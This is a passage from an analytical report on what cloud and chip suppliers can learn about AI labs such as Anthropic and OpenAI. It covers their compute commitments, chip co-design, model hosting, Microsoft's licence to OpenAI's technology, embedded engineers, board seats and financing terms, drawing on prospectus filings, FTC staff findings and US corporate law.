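The lowest figure, at least $475 billion, covers Anthropic's cloud purchases and comes from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At least $389.9 billion of that goes to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The remaining $85 billion or so is close to the $86 billion maximum that Parekh gives for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Adding agreements to lease chips raises Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

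| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | October prospectus, Kahn | Cloud purchases from the main partners |
| At least $518 billion | September draft, 凤凰网 citing Reuters | Infrastructure spending over ten years |
| $542–567 billion | October prospectus, Forlini | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028–2031 |
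| Up to $750 billion | October prospectus, Kahn; draft, Parekh | Cloud purchases and chip leases; Parekh's version includes up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| Roughly $800 billion | October prospectus, Mowshowitz | All compute commitments, without a breakdown |
| About $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus of 2 November, Cape Fear Advisors | Commitments of every kind |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together or reconciled exactly. The last figure is the most useful for the overall scale because it is the most recent and the broadest. It falls to $681.6 billion after excluding about $213.8 billion that depends on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier obtaining finance, or that falls under contracts one side can already end.

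Even this smaller figure probably includes some money that Anthropic could avoid paying. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount is due by September 2027. SpaceX's fees for the same period would be several times larger. Anthropic must therefore have counted most of them among its firmer commitments, even though it can give notice on both agreements early in 2027.

A competitor can use the public total to judge the scale of Anthropic's ambitions. A supplier knows more about its own part, including how much capacity will arrive at each site each month. Some of this is public in outline. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital, describes an agreement for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs from 2027 to 2031, which the chip company Broadcom will help design and supply.

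A lab doesn't fully control what becomes public, since publicly traded suppliers publish their own accounts of large contracts. In *Adding it Up* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. For example, Akamai, a cloud and internet services company, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

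Anthropic also plans to rely less on its competitors by arranging its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Other companies will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the chips inside. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026, with lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

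Anthropic Direct changes who learns about the lab's plans, and when. Anthropic secures the buildings and power early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". A landlord or electricity company would learn a site's size and location years ahead, but not which chips it would house. The chip supplier would learn of the lab's plans later than under an ordinary cloud contract.

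Some of Anthropic's rivals may still be involved in its infrastructure. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A company that finances a data centre normally wants to know what it is for and when it will open. Buying TPUs through Broadcom probably wouldn't hide the order from Google either, because TPUs are Google's chips.

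### What a lab discloses when it helps to design a chip

Cloud companies design AI chips partly to avoid paying for Nvidia's. A chip works best if its designers know what it will run, so labs advise them while the design can still change, which is called co-design. A lab that orders an existing chip only has to choose it from a list, but in co-design it has to explain what its future models will need, particularly in memory, number formats and communication between chips.

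A supplier can learn the most about a model's size from its memory requirements. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least ten chips with 100 gigabytes apiece. The chips also have to store some data for every token in a conversation. If each token needed 0.2 megabytes, a million-token conversation would take up another 200 gigabytes. A lab that asked for much more memory might be planning larger models or longer conversations.

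The designer can narrow this down if the lab also says how fast the model must answer. To produce each token, the chips normally must read every parameter in use from memory. Suppose ten chips together can read 40,000 gigabytes per second, and the lab wants 100 tokens per second for each user. The chips can then read at most 40,000 ÷ 100 = 400 gigabytes per token, so at one byte each the model can use no more than 400 billion parameters at a time.

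A training bill reveals only the product of a model's parameter count and its number of training tokens. A supplier that also had a separate limit on the parameter count could estimate the amount of training data. The limit is approximate because some methods produce several tokens each time the parameters are read, and because the lab may give a range of requirements that covers several possible models.

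A lab's request for a new number format comes closer to revealing a technical secret. Most AI calculations don't need very precise numbers, and storing each number in four bits instead of eight halves the memory and can roughly double the speed. But a model trained carelessly at this lower precision may perform badly. Engineers build the formats into a chip's circuits, so a lab that wants a new one has to ask before the chip goes into production. If a lab asked for circuits that train in a four-bit format, the chip's designers could infer that the lab had found a way to train well this way, or expected to, but they wouldn't learn the method.

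The links a lab wants between its chips can reveal something about its model's structure. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many specialised parts, which may be on different chips. The chips then have to send tokens to one another constantly, and almost any chip may need to reach any other. A model that uses all its parameters for every token has more regular traffic. A lab that wanted very fast links among hundreds of chips might therefore be planning a large mixture-of-experts model. Few competitors would now be surprised by that plan, but the number of chips the lab wanted to connect might still be informative.

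A lab can limit what it discloses to chip designers. It could give them test programs that use memory and networks the way its models do but contain none of the models' trained parameters. It doesn't need to share its training data or most of its training procedure with them.

At least two labs have worked with suppliers on chip design. In November 2024, Anthropic described a "deep collaboration" with Amazon and said it was working closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future generations of Trainium. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Microsoft had shared its designs for the Maia chip and that the two companies had refined it and tested it with OpenAI's models, so Microsoft was disclosing its plans too. Neither lab has published what it told the chip designers about its models, so the public statements confirm that co-design took place but not how much information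 the companies exchanged.

FTC staff, who had access to private documents, list confidential chip co-design among the sensitive information that other companies may lack. They report that a participant in one partnership estimated that co-design had made the supplier's chips better for their price. At least one cloud company also wanted to make sure that a major lab didn't train its models only on a competitor's chips. Even a supplier with no interest in copying a lab's models would have reason to want the lab's advice, simply to sell chips.

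Co-design advice is probably the information in a lab's orders that would help a rival most. It concerns models that may be years away, and it can rule out some possible designs.

### Nvidia's view across labs

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every major lab or to the cloud companies that serve them. It has also invested in several labs and trains its own Nemotron models. A cloud company knows a lot about the labs it hosts and little about the others, while Nvidia knows less about each lab but can compare orders across the industry.

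Nvidia supplied all the chips in the SpaceX contracts, roughly 325,000 for Anthropic and 110,000 for Google, and it also sells to the other cloud companies that Anthropic uses. If several of these companies increased their orders for the same type of chip at once, Nvidia would notice before any single buyer knew what the rest were doing. It could then estimate how fast the industry was expanding and when the next generation of large training runs might start.

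Nvidia is less able to tell which lab an order is for. When a cloud company places the order, Nvidia may not know who will use the chips, and the cloud company can later move them from one customer to another. Nvidia might find out from the lab's engineers, if they asked for technical help, or from a public announcement. When chips were scarce and it had to decide which orders to fill first, Nvidia would also want to know who would use them.

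Press reports in August 2026 said that Nvidia had sought the right to approve cloud companies' customers, and Nvidia denied having paused the programme. Such a right could give Nvidia much of the information it can't get from its sales, because a cloud company would presumably have to name a customer before renting chips to it, and might have to say how many the customer wanted.

Nvidia also learns less about labs' plans as they adopt other chips. Anthropic's plans for 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs and up to five gigawatts of Trainium don't involve Nvidia's AI chips, so Nvidia would know little more about them than the public does. Google and Amazon know the details of those orders, and both compete with Anthropic more directly than Nvidia does.

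## What suppliers learn from hosting, licensing and working on the models

Usage records and capacity orders give a supplier indirect evidence about a lab's models. Suppliers also deal with the models directly when they sell access to them through their own clouds. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's technology and may place its own staff inside OpenAI.

### What a hosting platform records

Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Model Catalog are model-hosting platforms, cloud services that sell access to many companies' models. A business can use them to build AI into a product without training a model or signing a contract with each lab. DoorDash, for example, used Bedrock for a voice assistant. Each platform also sells its host's own models.

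To bill a customer, the host has to record which model the customer called and how many tokens went in and came out. It will usually also measure how long each answer took. Suppose a bank sends 200 billion tokens to a lab's model in a month and gets 10 billion back. At $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, it owes $600,000 + $150,000 = $750,000. From the ratio of 20 tokens in for every one out, the host can also guess that the bank is mostly using the model to read long documents, without opening any of them.

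The host can compare these figures with its own models' sales. If the bank had been using the host's cheaper model and moved most of its traffic to the lab's new one within a week, the host would know which of its products had lost the business and how much more the bank was willing to pay, while the lab would see only a rise in sales. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company tracks how often customers use its own models relative to other companies' and uses the results to make business decisions, but staff left open whether any host had copied a popular type of model.

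A host may also learn something about a model's size from its response times. It can use the speed it measures to put an upper limit on the number of parameters in use, just as a chip designer can with the speed a lab asks for. Any customer can time the responses, but only the company running the servers knows which chips produced them. A host that passes requests on to the lab's own servers doesn't have this advantage.

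Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, but each has records only of its own sales, so a host could mistake customers moving to another cloud for a fall in demand.

At least one supplier could fill this gap. FTC staff found that it received customer counts for the lab's own API, the interface through which customers' software calls a model directly. Staff note that the supplier might not have had this information without the partnership.

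A supplier can collect hosting data about a lab without owning shares in it. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models by May 2024, many from companies outside the three partnerships that the FTC studied. A small developer that lists its model there gives Microsoft the same kind of sales data as a large partner would, but doesn't receive billions of dollars of investment in return.

### Parity clauses and advance notice of launches

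A cloud company doesn't want its customers to wait for a new model that the lab already sells directly. It may therefore ask for a parity clause, which requires the lab to treat the partner's platform no worse than its own service or other clouds. One company wrote in an internal document that its "core ask" of its lab had been to receive models and updates at the same time as they became available elsewhere. It had also sought equal features, prices, regional availability and marketing, and equal pay for the lab's salespeople when they sold through the cloud company's platform.

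That document records what the company wanted, which may be more than it got. But FTC staff found that at least one partnership effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. The lab also couldn't keep a substantially better model for customers who bought from it directly.

A host needs time to prepare for the launch of a large model. It has to set aside enough chips in each region, get the model running well on them and test it under heavy traffic. It also has to enter the price in its billing system, write instructions for customers and brief its sales staff. So the host needs to know the launch date, the model's memory needs, the expected demand and the price before the public does. If the host's own AI developers learned these details, they could bring forward a competing release or cut their prices on the morning of the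 launch.

The FTC's report doesn't say how much notice suppliers received. A lab can limit what it reveals by using a code name, dealing only with a small launch team and withholding the price until the last day. Its need for chips is harder to hide, because the host has to take them from other customers or from its own researchers.

Microsoft has a stronger right than parity. Under an amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Microsoft can't decide whether to support a capability without learning what it is, so it may get advance notice even of products it turns down.

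The same agreement lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud, so other suppliers will also gather sales data on OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows the company for its business customers, reports that in February Amazon's cloud had already become the only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing AI agents. Amazon also said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

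### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

A host may sell a model without having the right to study it. Microsoft negotiated much broader rights with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained why in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI researchers had to manage with less computing power. The technology news site GeekWire quoted him as saying that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". He therefore wanted Microsoft to have access to the resulting intellectual property and to keep building its own expertise.

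Nadella had an interest in presenting the deal as a risky investment that Microsoft had sensibly protected. But his account fits an email he wrote in April 2022, long before the trial, in which he said he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the 1980s IBM built a successful personal computer but left the operating system to Microsoft, which became the more powerful company.

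Microsoft obtained its original rights through investments in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Those rights included a 2020 licence for GPT-3, an early language model. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" and an exclusive licence to use the technology and sell products based on it, although OpenAI could also sell its own products.

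Those early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Microsoft also couldn't pursue AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

Nadella described the practical value of the licence in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman. He said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft could continue the work itself: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

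Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the terms of their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI's summary (2025) separates the finished models from the research behind them. The table lists what Microsoft may use under the new terms and what a competitor could learn from each item.

| Technology | What a competitor could learn | How long Microsoft's rights last |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products, including architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning them | A model's exact size and design, what it costs to run and how OpenAI adapts it | Through 2032, including models made after AGI |
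| Research: confidential methods for developing models, and models meant only for research or internal use | How OpenAI trains its models and what it has not released | Through 2030, or until an expert panel verifies AGI if that is sooner |
| Data-centre hardware and software | How OpenAI runs large clusters efficiently | Microsoft keeps these rights; OpenAI gave no separate end date |
| Consumer hardware | Designs for OpenAI's own devices | Excluded |

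A model's weights are the values of its parameters after training, and its architecture is the design that connects them. With both, Microsoft's engineers could run, alter and test the model in ways that ordinary customers can't. But they couldn't tell from the weights which data OpenAI had used or which training methods it had tried and abandoned. The research rights cover those methods, and are the only rights in the summary that clearly cover models OpenAI doesn't plan to release.

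A company learns more from a licence when it also has the lab's computing bill. In the earlier example of 216 million chip-hours, the possible amount of training data varied nearly sevenfold, mostly because the supplier didn't know the model's size. If the supplier knew from the architecture that the model used 1 trillion parameters for each token, it could narrow the estimate to between 39 trillion and 65 trillion tokens. Microsoft may not need to estimate, since the OpenAI research it has licensed includes training methods.

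The October 2025 terms also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology for this before anyone has declared AGI, its models are subject to compute thresholds, presumably limits on how much computing it may use to train them. OpenAI said the thresholds were much larger than the systems behind the leading models of the time, so they probably left Microsoft plenty of room. The companies evidently expected that Microsoft might use OpenAI's technology to build competing models, and they agreed to limit this rather than forbid it.

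The April 2026 amendment made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products non-exclusive but kept its 2032 end date. This changes who else may sell OpenAI's technology but has little effect on what Microsoft can learn from it. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the research rights or the expert panel. The research rights may continue as before, or the companies may have changed them privately.

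In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to share revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a total that The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*, which points to three models that Microsoft has developed itself, therefore goes too far in arguing that giving up exclusivity makes sense only if Microsoft no longer needs it.

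Microsoft can also use those payments to calculate the revenue they are based on. If OpenAI paid a 20% share, for instance, a $2 billion payment would mean $10 billion of revenue. Microsoft will lose this source of information once the payments reach the cap.

FTC staff found similar motives in suppliers' private documents but did not name the companies. One supplier expected its partnerships to "serve as a bridge until our own model is competitive". Another hoped to learn the "art" of refining such models more quickly. Early in one partnership, the possible areas of collaboration included "pretraining algorithmic insights", which would be ideas for improving the first and longest stage of training. A supplier also planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

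These papers are good evidence that suppliers saw the partnerships as a way to learn how to build models, but weaker evidence of how much the suppliers learned, because several describe plans. A lab can also be slow to cooperate. According to press reports, Microsoft complained that OpenAI was slow to hand over technical documentation.

### Embedded engineers and support meetings

Even complete documentation leaves out a lot of what a research team knows. Suppose a training run became unstable and the lab's engineers fixed it after trying ten settings. The final code contains only the setting that worked, but someone who was there also knows which nine failed, and could save another team weeks of expensive experiments.

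In at least one partnership, employees of one company could join teams at the other, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One company that responded to the FTC called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property.

Staff don't name the partnership, but Nadella's testimony shows that Microsoft has the right to embed employees at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft could at first embed 20 full-time employees, and will in future be entitled to one for every ten people OpenAI employs. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, Microsoft could embed 500. The number who have worked there isn't public, and how much Microsoft learns from them depends heavily on which teams they joined. An engineer who connects OpenAI's models to Microsoft's office software would learn much less about training than one who works with the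 researchers.

Another document in the FTC study describes an interest in having senior data scientists and engineers work with the partner to make models answer faster, improve fine-tuning, support training and study new architectures. A supplier could use almost all of those skills on its own models. Embedded engineers are also harder to separate from a competing team than documents are, because they remember what they learned after the work ends.

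Labs can also learn about their suppliers. A lab's engineers may join the supplier, where they could learn about its chips, networks and perhaps its plans for new data centres.

Support meetings are less intimate but far more common. Labs use them to ask for repairs and to suggest improvements to networking, storage and hosting platforms. One company told the FTC that its product and business staff might attend to discuss implementation or to report on performance and finances, so a meeting about a technical problem could also cover business matters.

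Labs would find it hard to give up such meetings, because large clusters break down often and the engineers who built them can usually repair them fastest. A lab can send only technical staff and describe a fault without explaining the experiment behind it, although this may make the fault harder to find.

### What the labs get in return

Labs agreed to give suppliers much of this information. Nadella said that in exchange, Microsoft gave OpenAI $13 billion of investment, custom-built supercomputers, cloud services and the freedom to keep selling its own technology despite the exclusive licence. In 2026 OpenAI still told investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

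Labs in the FTC study also got discounts on computing, some significantly larger than certain discounts that cloud companies advertise. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI servers to customers who committed for three years. FTC staff couldn't tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good prices.

Hosting brings a lab customers, particularly large companies that already buy from the cloud provider. Embedded engineers and frequent support help the lab avoid failures, and an ordinary developer might have to pay extra for that service. At least one lab sought, or planned to seek, training data from its supplier's products. Suppliers that run search engines, office software or video services have a lot of data that a lab couldn't collect from the open web.

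A lab may still have agreed to share more than it wanted to. FTC staff note that few companies could provide so much money and computing, and that it isn't clear whether the labs could have obtained either without accepting the other terms. OpenAI's history fits this explanation. As more companies became willing to fund and supply it, OpenAI won an end date for Microsoft's research rights, an exclusion for consumer hardware and the freedom to use other clouds. But Microsoft also gained rights to models made after AGI.

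The licence may permit a Microsoft researcher to study OpenAI's architecture while designing a Microsoft model. But telling that researcher another lab's launch date would probably be leakage, because Microsoft received the date only to prepare its servers.

### Amazon's and Google's narrower rights in Anthropic

Neither Amazon nor Google has announced a licence to Anthropic's technology like Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's. Amazon did arrange to use Claude in its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon's engineers would learn how well Claude handles spoken requests and where it fails, but any large customer that tested the model carefully could learn much the same.

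Anthropic's stock market filing also suggests that its suppliers have no licence as broad as Microsoft's. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 documents filed with the prospectus, including a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and Broadcom. It describes none of them as a licence to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training methods. Anthropic would probably have had to file a licence that broad because it would matter so much to investors.

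That evidence isn't conclusive. A company doesn't have to file every commercial contract, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of those it did file, including chip prices and the amounts of capacity behind Amazon's funding. An unpublished agreement could include narrower rights to test models or receive technical information.

The FTC study suggests that at least one of the two suppliers had some access to Anthropic's technology. Staff found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technologies, a term that covers models, training methods and source code. Only one of the three partnerships involved OpenAI, so at least one of those that gave access must have been with Anthropic. That access may have amounted to little more than permission to test and sell Claude, since models count as core technologies.

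When a host runs Claude on its own servers, the weights have to be on those servers. Amazon or Google may therefore physically hold a copy of a model that it has no right to examine, whereas Microsoft has a contractual right to use OpenAI's weights. Anthropic relies largely on the host's contracts and security systems to keep the host's employees from opening the files.

Anthropic's stronger position is probably due in part to timing. Nadella portrayed OpenAI in its early years as a company that nobody else would fund. Anthropic had both Google and Amazon as investors by the end of 2023, so it could use each as leverage in negotiating with the other. Neither would have had much reason to pay for a deep licence to Claude if the other could get the same, and Anthropic had reason not to give its training methods to two competitors.

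## What board seats and investor rights disclose

A supplier that hosts a lab's models can learn what they cost to run and who buys them. It needs other sources to learn how long the lab's money will last, which investors the lab hopes to raise more from, or what its leaders disagree about. Much of this is in the board pack, the set of papers that a company sends its directors before each meeting.

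FTC staff list a board's usual duties as overseeing strategy, planning, approving budgets, raising funds, complying with the law and deciding on major changes to the company. Directors need documents for all of these duties. They can't approve a budget without seeing expected revenue, wages and computing costs, or a share sale without knowing the price and the likely buyers. At an AI lab, they may also see a model's planned release date and the results of its safety tests.

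Suppose a lab's board pack shows that it has $6 billion in cash and spends $500 million more each month than it takes in. At that rate, the lab will run out of money in 12 months unless it raises more. A supplier negotiating a new investment could use that date to decide how long to hold out for better terms. The supplier couldn't work out the date from its own billing records, which only show what the lab pays it.

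Directors don't always hear much about products. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in 2024 that the board first learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 model into its Bing search engine in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released the model. Microsoft's engineers must have been working with GPT-4 for some time by then, so a commercial partner can learn about a lab's next model earlier than the lab's directors do.

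### Directors, observers and shareholders

An investor can see board papers or similar information through a director, a board observer, or information rights, which are contractual rights to receive reports, forecasts or notice of decisions.

A director has the widest access to a company's information and the strictest duties. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, directors owe loyalty to the company on whose board they sit and may not use its secrets to benefit another company. But in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware judge wrote that when a director serves as a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. A director nominated by a cloud company might therefore be free to brief that company's executives, unless the lab's agreements forbid it.

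A board observer attends meetings and receives papers but has no vote. Observers' duties come mainly from a contract, which usually requires confidentiality and may let the company withhold papers or ask observers to leave the room. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a US appeals court held that two observers weren't liable as directors for a misleading listing document, partly because observers don't owe shareholders a director's duties. An observer is often an employee of the investing supplier and so owes it loyalty, but owes the lab only the confidentiality the contract requires.

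Shareholders without a board seat usually get information through an investors' rights agreement. Many US start-ups adapt a model contract from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body. The NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) lists information rights among the most common subjects of such contracts. Large investors typically receive annual and quarterly accounts and the next year's budget.

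The model contract also defines who counts as a competitor, which matters because companies commonly refuse to send reports to competitors. An investment fund doesn't count if it owns less than 20% of any competing company and can't appoint directors there. A cloud company that sells its own AI models couldn't rely on that exception, and a footnote advises caution with "strategic investors that may in fact compete". But the definition also has an optional blank for naming an investor that will never count as a competitor. A supplier with enough bargaining power could ask to be named there.

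| | Director | Board observer | Shareholder with information rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually receives | All board papers, and wide access to other records | Board papers, except any the lab withholds | Regular accounts and the annual budget |
| Role at board meetings | Speaks and votes | Attends without a vote | Doesn't attend |
| Duty to the lab | Loyalty and care under company law | Mainly confidentiality under a contract | Mainly confidentiality under a contract |
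| How access usually ends | The director resigns, or voters replace them | The contract ends or the investor gives up the seat | The investor sells its shares, or the lab lists on a stock exchange |

### Microsoft and OpenAI's board

Reid Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn, which he co-founded. He was also a director of OpenAI until March 2023, and according to the FTC report the two roles overlapped for more than three years. During that time Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and largest investor. If OpenAI's directors had discussed using another cloud, Hoffman would have had a duty to OpenAI to keep the discussion secret and a duty to Microsoft to protect its interests.

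There is no public evidence that Hoffman passed information to Microsoft. When he left OpenAI's board, he said he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, and did not cite Microsoft as a conflict. He had also co-founded Inflection, a competing AI developer. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive in March 2024 to run its own AI division. Hoffman therefore had inside knowledge of OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection, all of which developed AI models.

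Despite its investor rights and the roughly $13 billion it had promised OpenAI, Microsoft learned of the board's dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 only shortly before the public did. FTC staff found that at least one partnership gave the supplier advance notice of important decisions, and that executives at one supplier could consult with or advise the lab. They don't name the partnerships. Either Microsoft had no right to advance notice in 2023, the right didn't cover the dismissal of a chief executive, or OpenAI's directors ignored it.

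Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Court records from Elon Musk's lawsuit include messages in which Altman discussed candidates for the new board with Satya Nadella and other Microsoft executives, who gave their opinions. The messages are good evidence that Microsoft had influence when OpenAI badly needed its support, but weaker evidence that it got information from the board, since a company can help choose a director without hearing anything from that director afterwards.

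OpenAI announced at the end of November 2023 that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the new board. Microsoft gave the role to Dee Templeton, one of its vice-presidents. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in several countries were examining the partnership, and said it was confident in the board's direction.

When Microsoft gave up the seat, an OpenAI spokesperson cited in the FTC report said that Microsoft would continue to receive information and that there would be "regular stakeholder meetings to share progress on our mission". OpenAI planned to invite other partners and investors to these meetings too.

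OpenAI decides what to present at such meetings, whereas a board observer hears directors question the executives, disagree and consider plans that they later drop. Microsoft probably lost its view of OpenAI's internal arguments and undecided plans. It kept most of its access to settled facts, because that came from contracts separate from its observer's seat, including its licence to OpenAI's technology.

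### Financial reports that don't depend on a seat

Those contracts can give a supplier more recent figures than a director sees. According to the FTC report, one supplier saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates for its lab. Many boards meet every month or two, so a director who relied on board papers might see revenue figures several weeks later than the supplier.

Revenue is more informative alongside the API customer counts that at least one supplier received. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a week from 200,000 customers, or $500 each. A month after launching a new coding product, it earns $120 million a week. If it still has 200,000 customers, each now spends $600 on average, so existing customers have probably started using the product. If it has 240,000 customers, average spending hasn't changed and the growth has come from new customers. A competitor would plan a different response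 in each case, and a supplier with both figures could tell within weeks which kind of growth had occurred.

In at least one partnership, the contract explicitly required the lab to share financial and performance information. One company in the study called such financial information "very sensitive". At least one supplier regularly received sensitive financial and business information.

Staff also cite a document that described the lab's revenue forecasts to a board, apparently the supplier's own. Directors need such forecasts to judge whether a multi-billion-dollar investment is sound. But the same directors approve the budget for the supplier's own AI models, and they can't forget the lab's forecasts when they do.

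A large shareholder may also need a lab's results for its own accounts. Microsoft has used the equity method for its stake in OpenAI, which means recording its share of OpenAI's profits or losses every quarter. It needs figures from OpenAI to do this. In the three months to September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Outsiders, who didn't have those figures, divided the $3.1 billion by Microsoft's 27% stake and estimated that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion, although tax and changes in the size of the stake make this estimate rough.

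A supplier entitled to a share of a lab's profit or revenue also needs to follow the lab's finances. At the time of the FTC study, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion, and several partnerships included revenue-sharing agreements. According to FTC staff, at least some of the companies recognised that the supplier might one day buy the lab outright, which would give it another reason to follow the lab's finances closely.

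A supplier that gives up a board seat can therefore still receive information from the lab. The FTC study is better evidence of this than Microsoft's case alone. FTC staff describe all three partnerships as giving suppliers confidential financial and performance information, even though Anthropic's investors held non-voting shares. Microsoft's case doesn't show how much less a supplier learns without a seat, because nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI knows what OpenAI presents at its meetings with investors.

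### Anthropic's suppliers without votes

Anthropic kept its suppliers off the board from the start. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale to the public. Suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as the public's Class A shares but generally have no vote.

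Anthropic's board has seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of them. Shareholders elect the other three, but a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote. Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of Anthropic, can't elect anyone. The founders could still put a supplier's executive on the board, but no supplier could force them to.

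The evidence on board observers is weaker. Allocations, a private-investment platform, refers to court disclosures, reported in early 2025, that Google held about 14% of Anthropic but had no board seat or observer rights. That account is second-hand, and Google has bought more shares since. An Amazon spokesperson said in 2024 that Amazon had no seat on Anthropic's board.

Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement with its prospectus, as Rijo notes. If the agreement follows the usual pattern, large investors received regular financial reports while Anthropic was private and lost that right when the company listed in November 2026, with public reports replacing the private ones. US disclosure rules generally forbid a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential.

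Non-voting shareholders still have one legal way to seek board papers. Delaware law lets any shareholder ask to inspect certain records, including board minutes, for a proper purpose connected with the investment. Suspected mismanagement might qualify, but wanting to learn about a competitor wouldn't. A supplier would also have to make its request openly and perhaps defend it in court, so this is a poor way to gather commercial intelligence.

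The financing contracts are likely to disclose more. Zinner points out that they give suppliers rights that their shares do not, such as setting the conditions on which Anthropic can draw money. A company that pays when a condition is met has to find out whether it was met:

- **Google.** Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked the targets out of the published contract, but Google knows what they are and must learn whether Anthropic reaches them. After Google's share purchase in November, $10 billion of its conditional financing remained, according to Zinner.
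- **AMD.** The chip company agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic took delivery of its chips and put them to use. AMD needs to know how many are in use, because its payments depend on it. It paid the first $2.5 billion in November without waiting for those milestones.
- **Broadcom.** Anthropic can cover the quarterly rent on leased equipment with up to $42 billion of loan notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, so whenever Anthropic uses one, Broadcom learns that its customer would rather borrow at 9% than spend its cash. The rate rises to 13% during a "Breach Period", which Broadcom would need information to identify.

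The revenue targets are the most revealing of these conditions to a competitor in AI models, because they indicate how fast Anthropic and Google thought Anthropic could grow. AMD and Broadcom don't sell large models, so they have less use for what they learn.

Limits on share ownership may not reduce this reporting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that if Google's November purchase would have taken it over a contractual ownership threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and put the remaining money into a note. Noteholders are lenders, and lenders often require regular accounts, so Google could have received more information despite buying fewer shares.

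Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. It also doesn't show what Anthropic has reported under them.

### The US ban on shared directors

US law has restricted interlocking directorates, in which the same person or firm is represented on the boards of two competitors, since 1914. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if each has capital and retained profits above a threshold, which was about $50 million in 2025. Nobody has to prove that the person passed on information or that competition suffered. The ban also applies when one company places two people on the boards, on the theory that both act as its deputies.

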